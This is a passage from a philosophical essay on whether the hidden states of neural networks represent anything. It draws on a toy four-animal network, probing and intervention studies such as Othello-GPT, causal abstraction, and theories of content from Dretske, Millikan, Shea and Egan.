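Someone who agrees with Churchland might reply, as Dujmović and colleagues recognise, that these are not false matches. If a representation gets its content from its relations to the others, then two systems with the same matrix represent the stimuli in the same way, whatever features they use. But this implies that a network which responds only to the position of a dot represents dogs and aeroplanes just as a monkey does, at least while the dots are there. More plausibly, the two represent different things and the distances don't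 show it. Churchland also requires content to depend on causes in the environment, which would distinguish the two systems, but only by adding something that is not in the matrix.

### Whether separately trained networks converge

All the comparisons so far rely on giving both systems the same stimuli. Townsend describes Churchland's suggestion that we might not need a common reference point, because there would usually be only one way to fit two arrangements of prototypes together. Version A is a small exception because its birds are at one point and its fish at another, so we could fit a second copy onto it with the birds on the fish and every distance would still match. An arrangement of thousands of concepts is unlikely to be so symmetrical.

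Jha and colleagues (2025) showed that something like this can work with large models. They used text-embedding models, which turn a piece of text into a pattern of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar patterns. For each pair of models, they trained a translator to turn one model's patterns into the other's, without ever giving it both models' patterns for the same text. The translator had to produce patterns that resembled the second model's, preserve the relations between patterns, and recover the original pattern when it translated back. The translated patterns had a cosine similarity of up to 0.92 with the second model's own patterns for the same texts, where 1 means pointing in exactly the same direction.

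This is much stronger evidence of a shared arrangement than a high correlation between two lists. The translator had to match each text to its counterpart from the arrangement alone, which it could not have done if the only shared structure were a wide gap between two categories. The result also answers Fodor and Lepore's first worry better than Laakso and Cottrell did, because the models differed in design and number of dimensions, and nobody had to say what any dimension meant.

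Agreement between models of different kinds is much weaker. Huh and colleagues, who proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, compared language models with image models by checking whether each item had the same nearest neighbours in both. A score of 1 would mean that all the neighbours matched. The scores rose as the language models improved, but only to about 0.16, and they left open whether this was strong agreement obscured by noise or weak agreement with much still to explain. Townsend's face networks are another reason for caution, since they performed well but differed in which people they represented as similar.

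Even complete agreement would not settle what the patterns represent. Someone with two unlabelled street plans of the same town might match every junction by shape without learning which town it was. The text-embedding models were all trained on human writing, so it is reasonable to suppose that their shared arrangement has something to do with what the texts are about, but this inference relies on their history rather than on the distances. The experiment is also not a severe test of the problem of collateral information, since people who have known different grandmothers may differ more than models trained on many of the same kinds of text.

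Text-embedding models are also an unusually favourable case for Churchland, because their developers train them to put similar texts close together. Search software then uses the distances to decide which documents to return, so an error in a distance can make it return the wrong document. Most hidden layers are not trained or used this way, and a distance in them may affect nothing, as in version B.

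## Testing whether the network uses what was found

In version B of the four-animal network, anyone who records the third hidden unit can tell the robin and the salmon from the canary and the trout, but the network does not use this difference. Observers can often recover information from a hidden layer even when the system does not use that information, because much of it comes straight from the input. In the board game Othello, for example, the moves determine the position, so a network that only stored the list of moves would contain all the information about the position, and a powerful enough probe could recover it.

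### Usable information and used information

Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, distinguish four properties an internal state may have: it may carry information, the information may be useful for the system's goals, it may be in a format that the rest of the system could easily process, and the system may actually use it. A rat's brain might carry information about the texture of a maze's walls, which is useless for finding food but useful for finding a good place to climb out. Signals leaving the eye carry useful information about which objects are in view, but the brain has to process them much further before that information is easy to use.

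A state can have the first three properties without the fourth. Suppose we add to version A a third hidden unit that copies the first and has outgoing weights of zero. The new unit carries the information needed to compute the answer, in the same format as the unit the network uses, but it has no effect on the answer.

Baker and colleagues allow the word "representation" to cover states that a system doesn't use, because different research projects need different concepts. But they point out that we can't identify misrepresentation from information alone. Someone who puts on glasses that flip the image will at first reach to the left for things on the right. We would naturally say that their visual system misrepresents where things are, yet their internal states carry as much information about where things are as before. We notice the error only because the person uses those states to reach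 for something. If a representation must be able to be wrong, we need to know how the system uses its states.

### From a probe to an intervention

Tests of use usually start with a probe and end with an intervention.

| Step | What a good result supports |
|---|---|
| Train a probe on activation patterns and test it on new inputs | An observer can recover the variable from this layer |
| Train the same probe on a control task, and compare its score with simpler sources of the information | The score does not come only from the probe's own learning or from something obvious in the input |
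| Change the state that the probe found | Later processing depends on that state |
| Predict the exact change in output beforehand | The network treats the state as standing for this variable, at least in this task |
| Check the outputs that should not change | The intervention did not work by disturbing something else |

John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced control tasks in 2019. If the real task is to recover whether a word is a noun or a verb, the control task gives each word a random label and trains the same probe to recover that label. A probe that does well on the random labels must have memorised them. Its success on the real task is then weak evidence about the network.

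Version B shows how easily a probe can succeed. There are sixteen ways to label each of the four animals "yes" or "no". A linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a weight and compares the total with a threshold, can reproduce fourteen of them from version B's hidden layer. The other two group the robin with the trout and the canary with the salmon, and a nonlinear probe can reproduce those too. A perfect score on "robin or salmon" is therefore unremarkable. In version A, both birds have the same hidden pattern and so do both fish, so probes can reproduce only four of the labellings.

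A control task doesn't measure how much of a probe's score could come from the input alone. *Conditional probing* (2021) addresses this by measuring what a layer adds to a baseline, such as the model's initial encoding of each word. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) compares each score with a floor, the best score that probes achieve from a simple description of the input. One earlier study had trained probes to read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from a chatbot's activations, with accuracies of 94–98%. Garg's floor, which used only the wording of the conversations, was 92–98%. The language models that wrote these conversations had been told to play users with those attributes, so the text contained clues to them. The probes were therefore poor evidence that the chatbot had an internal model of its users, though it may still have had one.

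Other probes were trained to detect whether statements comparing numbers were true. When tested on Spanish–English translations, they were right 97% of the time, while a classifier that used only the wording did no better than chance.

Even a probe that passes all these comparisons shows only what an observer can recover. Two interventions can test whether version B uses that information. First, we run the network on the robin and copy in the third unit's value from a run on the canary. The hidden pattern changes from (1, 0, 3) to (1, 0, −3), but the answer is still "bird", so the network does not use the difference between the robin and the canary. Then we run it on the robin again and copy in the first two units' values from a run on the salmon. The pattern becomes (0, 1, 3) and the answer changes to "fish", so the network does use the difference between birds and fish.

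Both interventions produce hidden patterns that the network also produces by itself. Interventions that push activity far beyond its normal range are harder to interpret. In 2024 Anthropic researchers found a feature in their model Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. Beckmann and Queloz (2025) report in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* that when the researchers held the feature at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model answered that it was the bridge. The feature clearly affects the output, but we can learn little from that answer about what the feature does at ordinary levels.

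A failed intervention can also mislead. If the network holds two copies of a state, changing one may have little effect because the other still works.

### Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. A disc placed as black may therefore be white ten moves later, so keeping track of the board would help a program predict legal moves.

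In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained Othello-GPT, an eight-layer network whose only input is a list of moves, on 20 million games of random legal moves. They trained a second version on four-fifths of a set of about 140,000 championship games. On new games, the first version's top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained network.

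Li and colleagues then trained probes to predict whether each square was empty, black or white. They trained the same probes on a network with random weights for comparison. Always guessing "empty" would be wrong 47% of the time.

| Probe | Lowest error, trained network | Lowest error, random network |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 20.4% | 26.7% |
| Nonlinear | 1.7% | 25.4% |

The linear probes did only slightly better on the trained network than on the random one, which suggested that if the trained network encoded the board, it did so in a complicated way. The nonlinear probes did far better on the trained network, so their own computation can't explain all of their accuracy.

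To test whether the network used this information, Li and colleagues chose a square and adjusted the activations step by step until the probe classified it as holding a different disc. They had to repeat the change in successive layers, because otherwise the next layer partly restored the original board. Then they compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. If there were $N$ legal moves, they took the network's $N$ most probable moves and counted the illegal moves among them and the legal moves left out.

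Over 1,000 positions, the average was 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 with the activations unchanged. A second set of 1,000 positions was a harder test, because no sequence of legal moves could lead to them, so the network could not have memorised what follows. The average there was 0.06 errors, compared with 2.59.

This is unusually good evidence because the rules of Othello determine exactly which moves should change. The score also reflects side effects, since an edit that damaged the network's representation of the rest of the board would make it miss moves that were still legal or predict illegal ones.

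### A simpler code for the same board

The nonlinear probe might itself have computed part of the board state. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that earlier linear probes were less accurate because they had been trained to recover whether a disc was black or white. When linear probes were trained to recover whether the disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, accuracy rose from about 75% to 99.6%.

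We can see why the choice matters with a little algebra. Let $t$ be 1 if black is to move and −1 if white is. Let $m$ be 1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. The disc is black when $tm=1$ and white when $tm=-1$. Suppose that the network encodes $t$ and $m$ separately, and a linear probe for colour calculates $at+bm+c$, with a positive total meaning black. The two cases in which the disc is black require

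$$a+b+c>0 \quad\text{and}\quad -a-b+c>0$$

and adding these gives $c>0$. The two cases in which it is white require

$$a-b+c<0 \quad\text{and}\quad -a+b+c<0$$

and adding these gives $c<0$. No linear probe can satisfy all four. It fails for the same reason that a linear probe on version B cannot separate the robin and the trout from the other two animals. So the first linear probes failed because they asked for black and white, not because the network's encoding of the board was complicated.

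Using the linear code, Nanda and colleagues could edit the network's representation of the board by adding a single vector to the activations after each layer. The average number of errors was 0.10 when they changed a disc's owner and 0.02 when they erased a disc, compared with about 2.7 without an edit. Because the edit is so simple, it is much less likely that the editing procedure, rather than the network's own code, produced the right moves.

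They also found that the network does not always depend on the complete board. From about halfway through the game, it often worked out the correct legal moves before the layer where probes could first recover every square correctly. Late in the game most empty squares are legal moves, so a shortcut may be enough. But when Nanda and colleagues edited the board in 1,000 late positions, the network still averaged only 0.112 errors. It seems to use both its board and a simpler method at the same time.

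Later work strengthened part of this evidence and weakened another part. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models of different designs on the game. They report up to 99% accuracy in matching the models' internal features to the board without labelled examples, and very similar board features across the models. The board representation is therefore unlikely to be peculiar to one network, but these results don't show that the models use it.

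Garg used as a baseline the score from a description of the game that records who placed each disc but ignores later colour changes. The last column of the table shows what share of the gap between this baseline and a perfect score each probe closes.

| Probe | Accuracy | Floor | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, black or white | 0.74 | 0.80 | −0.30 |
| Nonlinear, black or white | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.45 |
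| Linear, mine or theirs | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.92 |

The linear score for black and white is therefore no evidence that the network tracks changes of colour. The nonlinear score is lower than Li and colleagues', probably because Garg trained the probes on fewer positions. The relative code passes the test easily.

### Causal abstraction

The Othello interventions test one state at a time. Causal abstraction tests whether a whole set of states works together like a simpler causal model, made up of variables and a rule for calculating each one from others. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes it as a common language for research on the mechanisms inside AI models, and researchers have also used it to analyse brains and the weather.

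A simple model of version B has three variables: the animal, its category and the answer. We can map the network onto it by treating (1, 0) in the first two hidden units as "bird" and (0, 1) as "fish", and ignoring the third unit. The simple model is a causal abstraction of the network if intervening on the network and then translating the result always gives the same outcome as making the corresponding intervention on the simple model:

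$$\tau\big(\text{Run}(L_i)\big)=\text{Run}\big(H_{\omega(i)}\big)$$

Here $L$ is the network, $H$ is the simple model and $i$ is an intervention on the network. The function $\tau$ translates the network's states into values of the simple model's variables, and $\omega$ translates interventions. For version B, we can copy the values of the first two hidden units from a run on any of the four animals into a run on any of the four. In all sixteen cases the answer fits the animal the values came from, as the simple model predicts.

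*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* argues that this can help ground content. Its example is a task with two shapes and two faces. The correct answer is "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. A simple model might have one variable for whether the shapes match, a second for whether the faces have the same expression, and a third that compares the first two. If a network implements this model, the part that corresponds to the second variable represents that the faces have the same expression, because it has the right causes and effects. Researchers have found this structure in a trained network, but only after rotating its hidden layer, since no set of individual units corresponded to either of the first two variables.

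A limitation of the argument is its assumption that the inputs and outputs already have content. If we renamed the four animals as two makes of car and two makes of bicycle, version B would have the same causal structure. The mapping shows which internal state plays the part of the category, but that state's content depends on what the inputs stand for.

### Every network and every algorithm

The result also depends on which mappings we allow. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under reasonable assumptions, any network can be mapped onto any algorithm if we allow any mapping. The assumptions are roughly that the network gives the right answers, is large enough, and keeps different inputs distinct from layer to layer.

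The four-animal network is small enough to show how this can happen. An algorithm could first check whether the animal is a robin or a salmon, then check whether it is a robin or a trout, and output "bird" if both checks give the same result.

| Animal | Hidden pattern in B | Robin or salmon? | Robin or trout? | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robin | (1, 0, 3) | yes | yes | bird |
| Canary | (1, 0, −3) | no | no | bird |
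| Salmon | (0, 1, 3) | yes | no | fish |
| Trout | (0, 1, −3) | no | yes | fish |

This algorithm is a strange way to recognise birds, and it relies on "robin or salmon", which version B does not use. But we can still map version B onto it by pairing each hidden pattern with the two answers in its row. To change the first answer for a robin from "yes" to "no" and keep the second under this mapping, we replace the robin's pattern with the trout's, which is in the row for "no" and "yes". The network then outputs "fish", as the algorithm predicts. The network's output also matches the algorithm's under every other intervention.

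The mapping is a cheat because it changes the first two hidden units whenever we ask to change "robin or salmon". Changing the third unit alone had no effect. But the results of the interventions agree, so the mapping still satisfies the definition of causal abstraction.

One remedy is to allow only linear mappings. This rules out the strange algorithm, because no linear probe can recover the labelling "robin or trout" from version B. It still allows rotations, which networks often require. *Parasite Features* (2026) notes that a stricter rule, that each variable must have its own set of units, is usually too strong for deep networks.

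But some networks violate the assumption that information is encoded linearly. Small networks trained to repeat sequences of symbols can encode each symbol as a vector whose direction identifies the symbol and whose length gives its position in the sequence. Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem the non-linear representation dilemma. If we consider only linear mappings, we may miss what such a network does, but if we allow non-linear ones, we have no principled way to limit their complexity.

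*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* accepts that a network implements an algorithm even under a contrived mapping, but argues that this explains little. We usually want an explanation to predict what the system will do with new inputs or after more training. The paper cites work that used linear mappings to find the variables behind a model's answers. Those variables helped predict whether the model would be right on variants of the task, such as when a price was in a different currency. The strange algorithm would fail such a test. If we gave version B a fifth input for a sparrow, with the same weights to the first two hidden units as the robin and none to the third, the network would output "bird". The algorithm makes no prediction for this input because the mapping has no row for the pattern (1, 0, 0).

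I think this is a better restriction than linearity, because it gives a reason to prefer one mapping to another.

### Harding's three conditions

Jacqueline Harding, one of that paper's authors, had already proposed in 2023 that a pattern of activity in a language model represents a property, in the context of a task, if it meets three conditions:

1. Information: the pattern carries information about the property.
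2. Use: the system uses that information to perform the task.
3. Misrepresentation: the pattern could, in principle, misrepresent the property.

A probe tests the first condition and an intervention tests the second. In version B, the third hidden unit meets the first condition for "robin or salmon" but fails the second, while the first two units meet both for "bird". The Othello edits are also relevant to the third condition. After an edit, the network predicts moves that fit a different board from the one the game produced, much as a person who was wrong about the position would. But the experimenters caused those errors. A more natural test would take the rare cases where the network predicts an illegal move and check whether the probes recover a wrong board on which that move would be legal.

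*Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that Harding's conditions make representation relative to a task, so claims about it are less general and less useful in explanations. If we gave version B a new output that came on for red animals and depended on the third unit, that unit would represent something in the new task but still nothing in the old one. This seems acceptable, because an intervention only tests use in the tasks we try. The paper also rejects the third condition, arguing that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything alone. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) also considers the condition redundant for its account of belief. It adds requirements of coherence and uniformity, which have no counterpart for properties such as a word's grammatical number.

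Harding's conditions don't fully answer Ramsey's objection about the gun, because its firing pin seems to meet all three. It seems to meet even the third, since a knock could move the pin when nobody has touched the trigger. The conditions are therefore more convincing as a test of which property a state represents than as proof that it represents anything.

### Signs of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz go further and argue that mechanisms like Othello-GPT's board amount to a kind of understanding. They distinguish three kinds. A model has conceptual understanding if it connects different appearances of one thing, as the Golden Gate Bridge feature does. It has state-of-the-world understanding if it tracks facts, including ones that change. It has principled understanding if it has found a rule that unifies many facts.

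Beckmann and Queloz imagine a sceptic who compares Othello-GPT to a climate model. An observer can find jet streams in the climate model's output, although no variable in it stands for them, and nobody would say that the model understands jet streams. Beckmann and Queloz give three replies. First, Othello-GPT encodes the board linearly, in a format that matches the game from a player's point of view. Second, the directions that encode neighbouring squares are close together, so a flattened plot of them looks like the board. Third, editing the encoded board changes the moves the network predicts.

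The third reply is the most important. The third unit in version B has a linear code, and a hedge can have the outline of a skyline, but that doesn't show that anything uses the code or the outline. Beckmann and Queloz acknowledge that they did not test whether the network uses the grid-like arrangement. They add that Li and colleagues found a weaker version of the arrangement even with a random network, so the probing method may have produced some of it. They also warn against generalising from a closed game with 64 squares to the open-ended world.

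Wu (2026), in *Map Users and Mapmakers*, accepts that Othello-GPT has a board representation and uses it, and asks which abilities follow. Suppose two systems have the same map of six places and the same procedure for finding routes. They give the same answers to every question about the map, including new questions. Both then receive a report on each of the fifteen possible connections between six places in a new area. One draws a new map and the other keeps using its old one. No test on the old map could have shown which system would learn the new one.

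Wu also distinguishes between learning from a description and learning from examples. A system might apply any rule it is told, yet be unable to work out a rule from examples that are sufficient to identify it. It might also learn from examples that someone else has chosen but be unable to choose informative ones itself, or lose what it has learned when the conversation ends.

The Othello interventions therefore support the claim that the trained network uses a representation of the board to predict moves. They don't establish that it could learn another game's rules from examples. Training did produce the board representation from examples, but that is an ability of the network together with its training procedure. Each ability needs its own evidence, and Wu does not conclude that AI systems lack the further ones. Wu credits systems that solve puzzles from a few examples with finding rules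 for themselves.

### Behaviour as the measure of an intervention

In all these experiments, the researchers judged an intervention by what the system did next. Li and colleagues counted legal moves, and we checked whether version B said "bird" or "fish". Behaviour is therefore part of the test of whether a network uses what was found. Friedman and Duede could welcome this, since they want behaviour to guide research on mechanisms.

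Interventions provide new evidence because they can produce responses that no stimulus would. No list of legal moves leads to the impossible positions in Li and colleagues' second set, and no input makes version B process a robin while its first two hidden units hold the salmon's values. These responses can distinguish networks that behave identically without intervention. If we set the first hidden unit to 1 during a run on the salmon, the "bird" output rises to 1 in version A but only to 0.1 in version C, which divides that unit's outgoing weight by 10.

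But an intervention can only reveal a use that affects something we measure. It also doesn't solve the problem of production. If we copy the salmon's hidden pattern into a run on the robin, version A's answer changes from "bird" to "fish", while version D's changes from "fish" to "bird" because its outputs are crossed. Both networks use the pattern, but the intervention doesn't show whether the pattern has a different content in version D or has the same content and leads to a wrong answer.

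## Choosing between rival descriptions of the content

Interventions show that version A uses its hidden pattern, but the recordings and interventions fit three descriptions of the first hidden unit's content. The unit could represent birds. It could represent "robin or canary", since only those two animals turn it on. Or it could be an instruction to say "bird", since its only effect is to turn on the "bird" output.

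Philosophers call a content like "robin or canary" disjunctive. We can always extend such a content to cover a mistake, as with the stuck fuel gauge that meant "half full, or stuck". Suppose a loose connection sometimes lets the trout input turn on the first hidden unit. We would like to say the network then mistakes a trout for a bird, but it would be right if the unit meant "robin, canary, or trout with a loose connection". If we later add an input for a sparrow and connect it as we connected the robin's, the unit will be right to turn on for a sparrow if it means "bird", but wrong if it means "robin or canary".

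| Content of the first hidden unit | A trout turns it on through the fault | A sparrow turns it on |
|---|---|---|
| Bird | wrong | right |
| Robin or canary | wrong | wrong |
| Whatever turns the unit on | right | right |
| Say "bird" | an instruction, so neither true nor false | an instruction, so neither true nor false |

The distances between patterns don't determine which description of the content is correct. Suppose we swap the input labels on version A, so that the inputs for robin and canary now stand for salmon and trout and vice versa, and swap the output labels to match. Every weight, activation and distance stays the same, and so does the result of every intervention. Yet the first hidden unit, which was active for birds, is now active for fish. Something outside the network must determine which cluster is about birds, and theories of content differ over what that is.

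### Dretske and functions acquired by learning

Fred Dretske holds that a state represents what it has the function of indicating. His example, discussed in Feser (2010), is bacteria that contain tiny magnets. The magnets align the bacteria with the Earth's magnetic field, which leads them down towards the oxygen-free water they need. A bar magnet held nearby can send them the wrong way. If the magnets' function is to indicate where the oxygen-free water is, they then misrepresent its location.

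Dretske saw a difficulty in his own example. The magnets' function might instead be to indicate the direction of the magnetic field. In that case they correctly indicated the field near the bacterium, and the bacterium was just unlucky that the field led somewhere harmful.

He found functions that come from learning more promising. Suppose a pigeon gets grain whenever it pecks while a red light is on. At first, an internal state $C$ responds to the light but has no effect on pecking. Training then connects $C$ to pecking because $C$ indicates that the light is on. As Stich summarises the theory, $C$ now has the function of indicating the light, so it represents the light.

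We set version A's weights by hand, so any functions it has come from its designer, like those of a fuel gauge. To apply Dretske's theory, suppose instead that a trainer produced the same weights by correcting the network's answers. The first hidden unit came to control the "bird" output because it indicated something about the animal. This favours the content "bird" over "say 'bird'", since the unit indicates something about the animal but only causes the answer. It also makes the response to the trout a mistake, if the connection was sound during training. But every bird in training was a robin or a canary, so the unit indicated "bird" and "robin or canary" equally well.

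In *Indication and adaptation*, Godfrey-Smith (1992) argues that Dretske's attempt to combine correlation with function fails, though in a way that points towards a better theory. One reason to separate the two is that a signal can be useful without being reliable. An animal that flees from ten harmless noises for every real predator may live longer than one that waits to be sure. Its alarm state seems to represent a predator, although a predator is usually absent when it occurs.

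### Millikan and what the consumer needs

Ruth Millikan's theory allows for an unreliable alarm because it explains content through the consumer, the mechanism that uses the representation. The content is whatever must be true for the consumer's response to do its job. Fleeing does its job only when there is a predator, so the alarm represents a predator even if one is rarely there. The same reasoning settles the case of the bacteria. In *Some Thoughts on Millikan's "Biosemantics"*, DeLancey explains that their magnets direct them away from oxygen, not towards north, because that is the useful interpretation. Swimming north doesn't help a bacterium if the water there is full of oxygen.

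In version A, the consumer is the "bird" output. If its job is to label birds correctly, it succeeds only when the animal is a bird, so the first hidden unit represents that a bird is present. If a trout turns the unit on, the unit misrepresents the animal, and the output gives the wrong label. Millikan also recognises representations that both describe the world and direct action, like a beaver's tail slap, which warns of danger and sends other beavers under water. The hidden unit would be one of these, so "say 'bird'" would be part of its content alongside the description. If the unit also helped to predict whether an animal has feathers or lays eggs, it would no longer direct a single action, and the purely descriptive content would be more plausible.

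It is hard to say exactly what the consumer needs. Usher (2004), in *Comment on Ryder's SINBAD Neurosemantics*, illustrates the problem with a frog that snaps at small dark moving things, most of which are flies. Eating a fly helps the frog survive and eating a dark dot does not, so according to the theory, the frog represents flies rather than dark dots. But the fly helps only because of its nutrients, so by the same reasoning the frog represents nutrients and not flies. The theory also implies that the frog could not represent flies and mosquitoes differently if it did the same thing with both, even if it could tell them apart. Usher also cites the implausible result that a male hoverfly misrepresents something when he chases an infertile female.

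We can create the same problem for version A by giving its labels a purpose. If a zookeeper uses them to decide which animals go in the aviary, then the zookeeper is their consumer and needs the animal to belong there, and a penguin is a bird that does not. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* reports that this kind of indeterminacy has been a leading reason people think that explaining content in natural terms might be doomed.

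Usher prefers to do without functions. On his statistical theory, a state represents the item with which it has the most mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Mistakes are then a normal result of noise and require no malfunction. Suppose the four animals appear equally often and the loose connection misfires for one trout in ten. The first hidden unit then carries 0.85 bits of information about whether the animal is a bird, but only 0.34 bits about whether it is either a bird or a trout. On this theory, the unit therefore represents birds, and its response to the trout is a mistake.

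However, the unit carries 1.00 bits about whether the animal is "a bird, or a trout for which the connection misfires". This description scores higher than "bird" because it fits the unit's behaviour exactly. Usher avoids such results by comparing only kinds that the system knows, but then we need to know which kinds those are. The theory also gives "bird" and "robin or canary" the same score.

Usher's best evidence against historical theories comes from an experiment on monkeys. Some neurons learned to respond to cats when the monkeys had to tell cats from dogs. After the task changed, the same neurons responded to animals with long legs. Usher thinks a theory based on history should probably say the neurons still represent cats, since they have been associated with cats for longest. A defender of such a theory could reply that the new training gave the neurons a new function. Usher answers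 that this makes the content depend on how the neurons respond now. But a function acquired through recent training differs from a present correlation, because a fault can change the correlation without any training.

### Structural correspondence

Another family of theories holds that a set of internal states represents a set of things at least partly because relations between the states mirror relations between the things. The philosophers Robert Cummins, Gerard O'Brien and Jon Opie have defended versions of this view. A rat's place cells are an example. These are neurons that each respond when the rat is in a certain place, such as one part of a maze. Cells for neighbouring places excite each other strongly, so the connections between the cells mirror the layout of the maze. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams,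 2025) describes models of route planning in which the rat's brain uses these connections to find the shortest way to a goal.

The usual objection is that structural correspondences are too easy to find. Of the 24 ways to pair the four animals with version A's four hidden patterns, eight preserve every distance, and four of those eight pair the fish with the birds' patterns. Williams imagines that distances between activity patterns in a frog's brain happen to match distances between asteroids in another galaxy, but nobody would say the frog represents asteroids.

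Misrepresentation is a related problem. If a map of Paris has a street in the wrong place, it corresponds perfectly to some possible city with the street there. The map is wrong only because it is supposed to be a map of Paris. Cummins separates what a representation's structure fits from its target, the thing the system is using it to represent. This distinction allows for mistakes, but something other than structure has to determine the target.

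Williams reports that most supporters now require the system to exploit the correspondence in a way that explains its success at a task. This requirement rules out the asteroids. It also means that the system's processing must be sensitive to the relations in the correspondence. If brain cells differed slightly in colour, their colours might match some pattern in the world, but nothing in the brain responds to a cell's colour. By this test, the distances in version A represent nothing, because each output takes input from one hidden unit and no part of the network compares one pattern with another. The hidden unit may still have a content, but it would have to get it another way.

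### Shea's task functions

Nicholas Shea, who proposed that clusters carry content, later developed a theory that uses both correlations and structural correspondences. It starts with the system's task functions, which are outcomes that the system produces robustly and that have been stabilised by natural selection, by learning from feedback, or by helping the system to survive. A state's content is the correlation or correspondence that features in a direct causal explanation of how the system achieves those outcomes.

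In a reply to critics of the theory, Shea, in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, applies it to a rat that sets off from a location L and finds food. A place cell that is active at the time correlates with at least three conditions:

- the rat is at L
- the rat is at a place with a little black dot on the floor
- the rat is at a place where certain visible features are at certain angles to one another

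The cell represents L rather than the dot. The rat's route led to food because the rat was at L, and that success reinforced the route and the processing that produced it. The dot did not help the rat reach the food. We could mention the dot in an explanation of the rat's success, but only by adding that the dot makes it likely that the rat is at L.

Shea treats the frog in the same way, since an insect's being black does not help the frog survive. He compares this to weighing scales, which are tipped by an object's mass and not its volume, even though heavier objects are often larger. He accepts that it may be unclear whether the relevant cause is that the object is a fly or that it is a flying nutritious object.

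For the trained version of the four-animal network, the task function is to give the label that the trainer rewards. If the trainer rewarded "bird" for a robin because a robin is a bird, then being a bird explains how the connections became established. To explain it by "robin or canary", we would have to add that robins and canaries are birds. So Shea's theory, unlike Dretske's, gives a reason to prefer "bird", and it counts the response to the trout as a mistake. But the content depends on the trainer. A trainer who mistook bats for birds would have rewarded the network for calling a bat a bird, so the unit's content might be closer to "animal that the trainer calls a bird".

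The theory also explains how two identical networks can differ in content. If one trainer connected the first two inputs to birds and another connected them to fish, the networks could end up with the same weights and still represent different animals. The theory is harder to accept when a network has no history. If somebody set all twelve of a network's weights to 0 or 1 by tossing a coin, the result would match version A about once in 4,096 attempts. On a historical theory, the matching network's hidden unit would represent nothing, although every recording and intervention would give the same results as for the trained network. Usher considers the corresponding claim about people, that an accidental duplicate of a person would have no beliefs, a serious drawback.

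### Egan's view of content as a gloss

Frances Egan doubts that these theories describe anything real. According to Egan's *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation*, the vehicles are real structures with causes and effects, but their content is a gloss, an informal description that theorists add for their own purposes. On this view, the frog's state has no single correct content. A biologist may say it means "fly" to explain the frog's place in its environment, "food" to explain how the frog survives, or "small dark moving thing" to explain how the mechanism works.

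In Egan's view, the scientific theory consists of an account of the computation and of how the structures correlate with things in the organism's normal environment. The first hidden unit adds the first two inputs. If we swap the labels, it still adds those inputs, and only the pairing of animals with inputs changes. We can call the unit a bird detector if we want to explain why the labels are right, or treat it as the instruction "say 'bird'" if we want to explain the output. Misrepresentation also depends on the gloss, so the trout is a mistake if we describe the unit as representing birds.

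Egan objects that Shea's theory also relies on such choices, because there are too many objective causal relations and only our interests can select among them. Shea replies that whether something caused a behaviour to become established does not depend on anyone's interests. Egan also thinks that correlations can explain an organism's success without mentioning content. Shea replies that correlations explain how the organism produces an outcome but not why that outcome counts as a success. His first reply is convincing for the black dot, which did nothing to help the rat. It is less convincing for the choice between flies and nutritious objects, because both descriptions pick out a cause and Shea accepts some indeterminacy.

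Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, object to Egan's view on different grounds. They argue that scientists cannot identify the vehicles without first assigning content. A neuroscientist looks for signals that correlate with, say, a cue or a feature of the stimulus, and provisionally takes a signal to represent it. Further experiments may lead the neuroscientist to revise both the content and the vehicle, for example from a neuron's firing rate to the timing of its spikes, or from a single cell to a whole population. Since scientists rely so heavily on content to find the vehicle, Mace and Roskies think that excluding content from the theory is a mere verbal manoeuvre.

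In *Author's Reply to Mace and Roskies*, Egan answers that the experimenter needs the stimulus feature, which helps to determine content but is not itself content. A provisional content can serve as a placeholder during the search, but helping the scientist discover something does not make it an essential property of the thing discovered.

The dispute threatens any claim to read content from structure alone. If a network's bird detector is a direction across several units, we can train a probe to find it only if we label the runs that had a bird as input. Egan seems right that this does not commit us to a content, since we could label the runs by animal and still not know whether the direction means "bird" or "robin or canary". But the labels already come from outside the network. Mace and Roskies's argument is stronger for brains than for artificial networks, where we know every activation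 exactly and a sparse autoencoder can find candidate directions without labels. Even then, a researcher has to look at the inputs to say what a direction is about.

### Connecting a language model to the world

The swapped labels raise a practical question about language models trained only on text. Their hidden patterns might represent things in the world, or only how people use words. In a thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, a clever octopus taps a telegraph cable between two islands, learns which signals tend to follow which, and starts sending its own replies. It has never seen a coconut, so it seems unable to mean anything by the signal for one.

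In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) argue that some language models can represent the world. They take two conditions for representation from theories like Dretske's, Millikan's and Shea's: an internal state must carry information about something in the world, and a history of selection must have given it the function of carrying that information.

They think language models easily meet the first condition, because the people who wrote the text were responding to the world. The connection is indirect, but so is most people's connection to enriched uranium, which they know about only from others.

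The second condition is harder to meet, because a language model's basic training rewards it only for predicting the next word or part of a word. Coelho Mollo and Millière's main argument relies on a later stage, in which human judges compare pairs of answers and developers adjust the model to favour the ones the judges prefer. If the judges prefer accurate answers, the training strengthens internal states that help the model get facts right. Those states then have the function of tracking the facts, and they misrepresent when the model makes a factual error.

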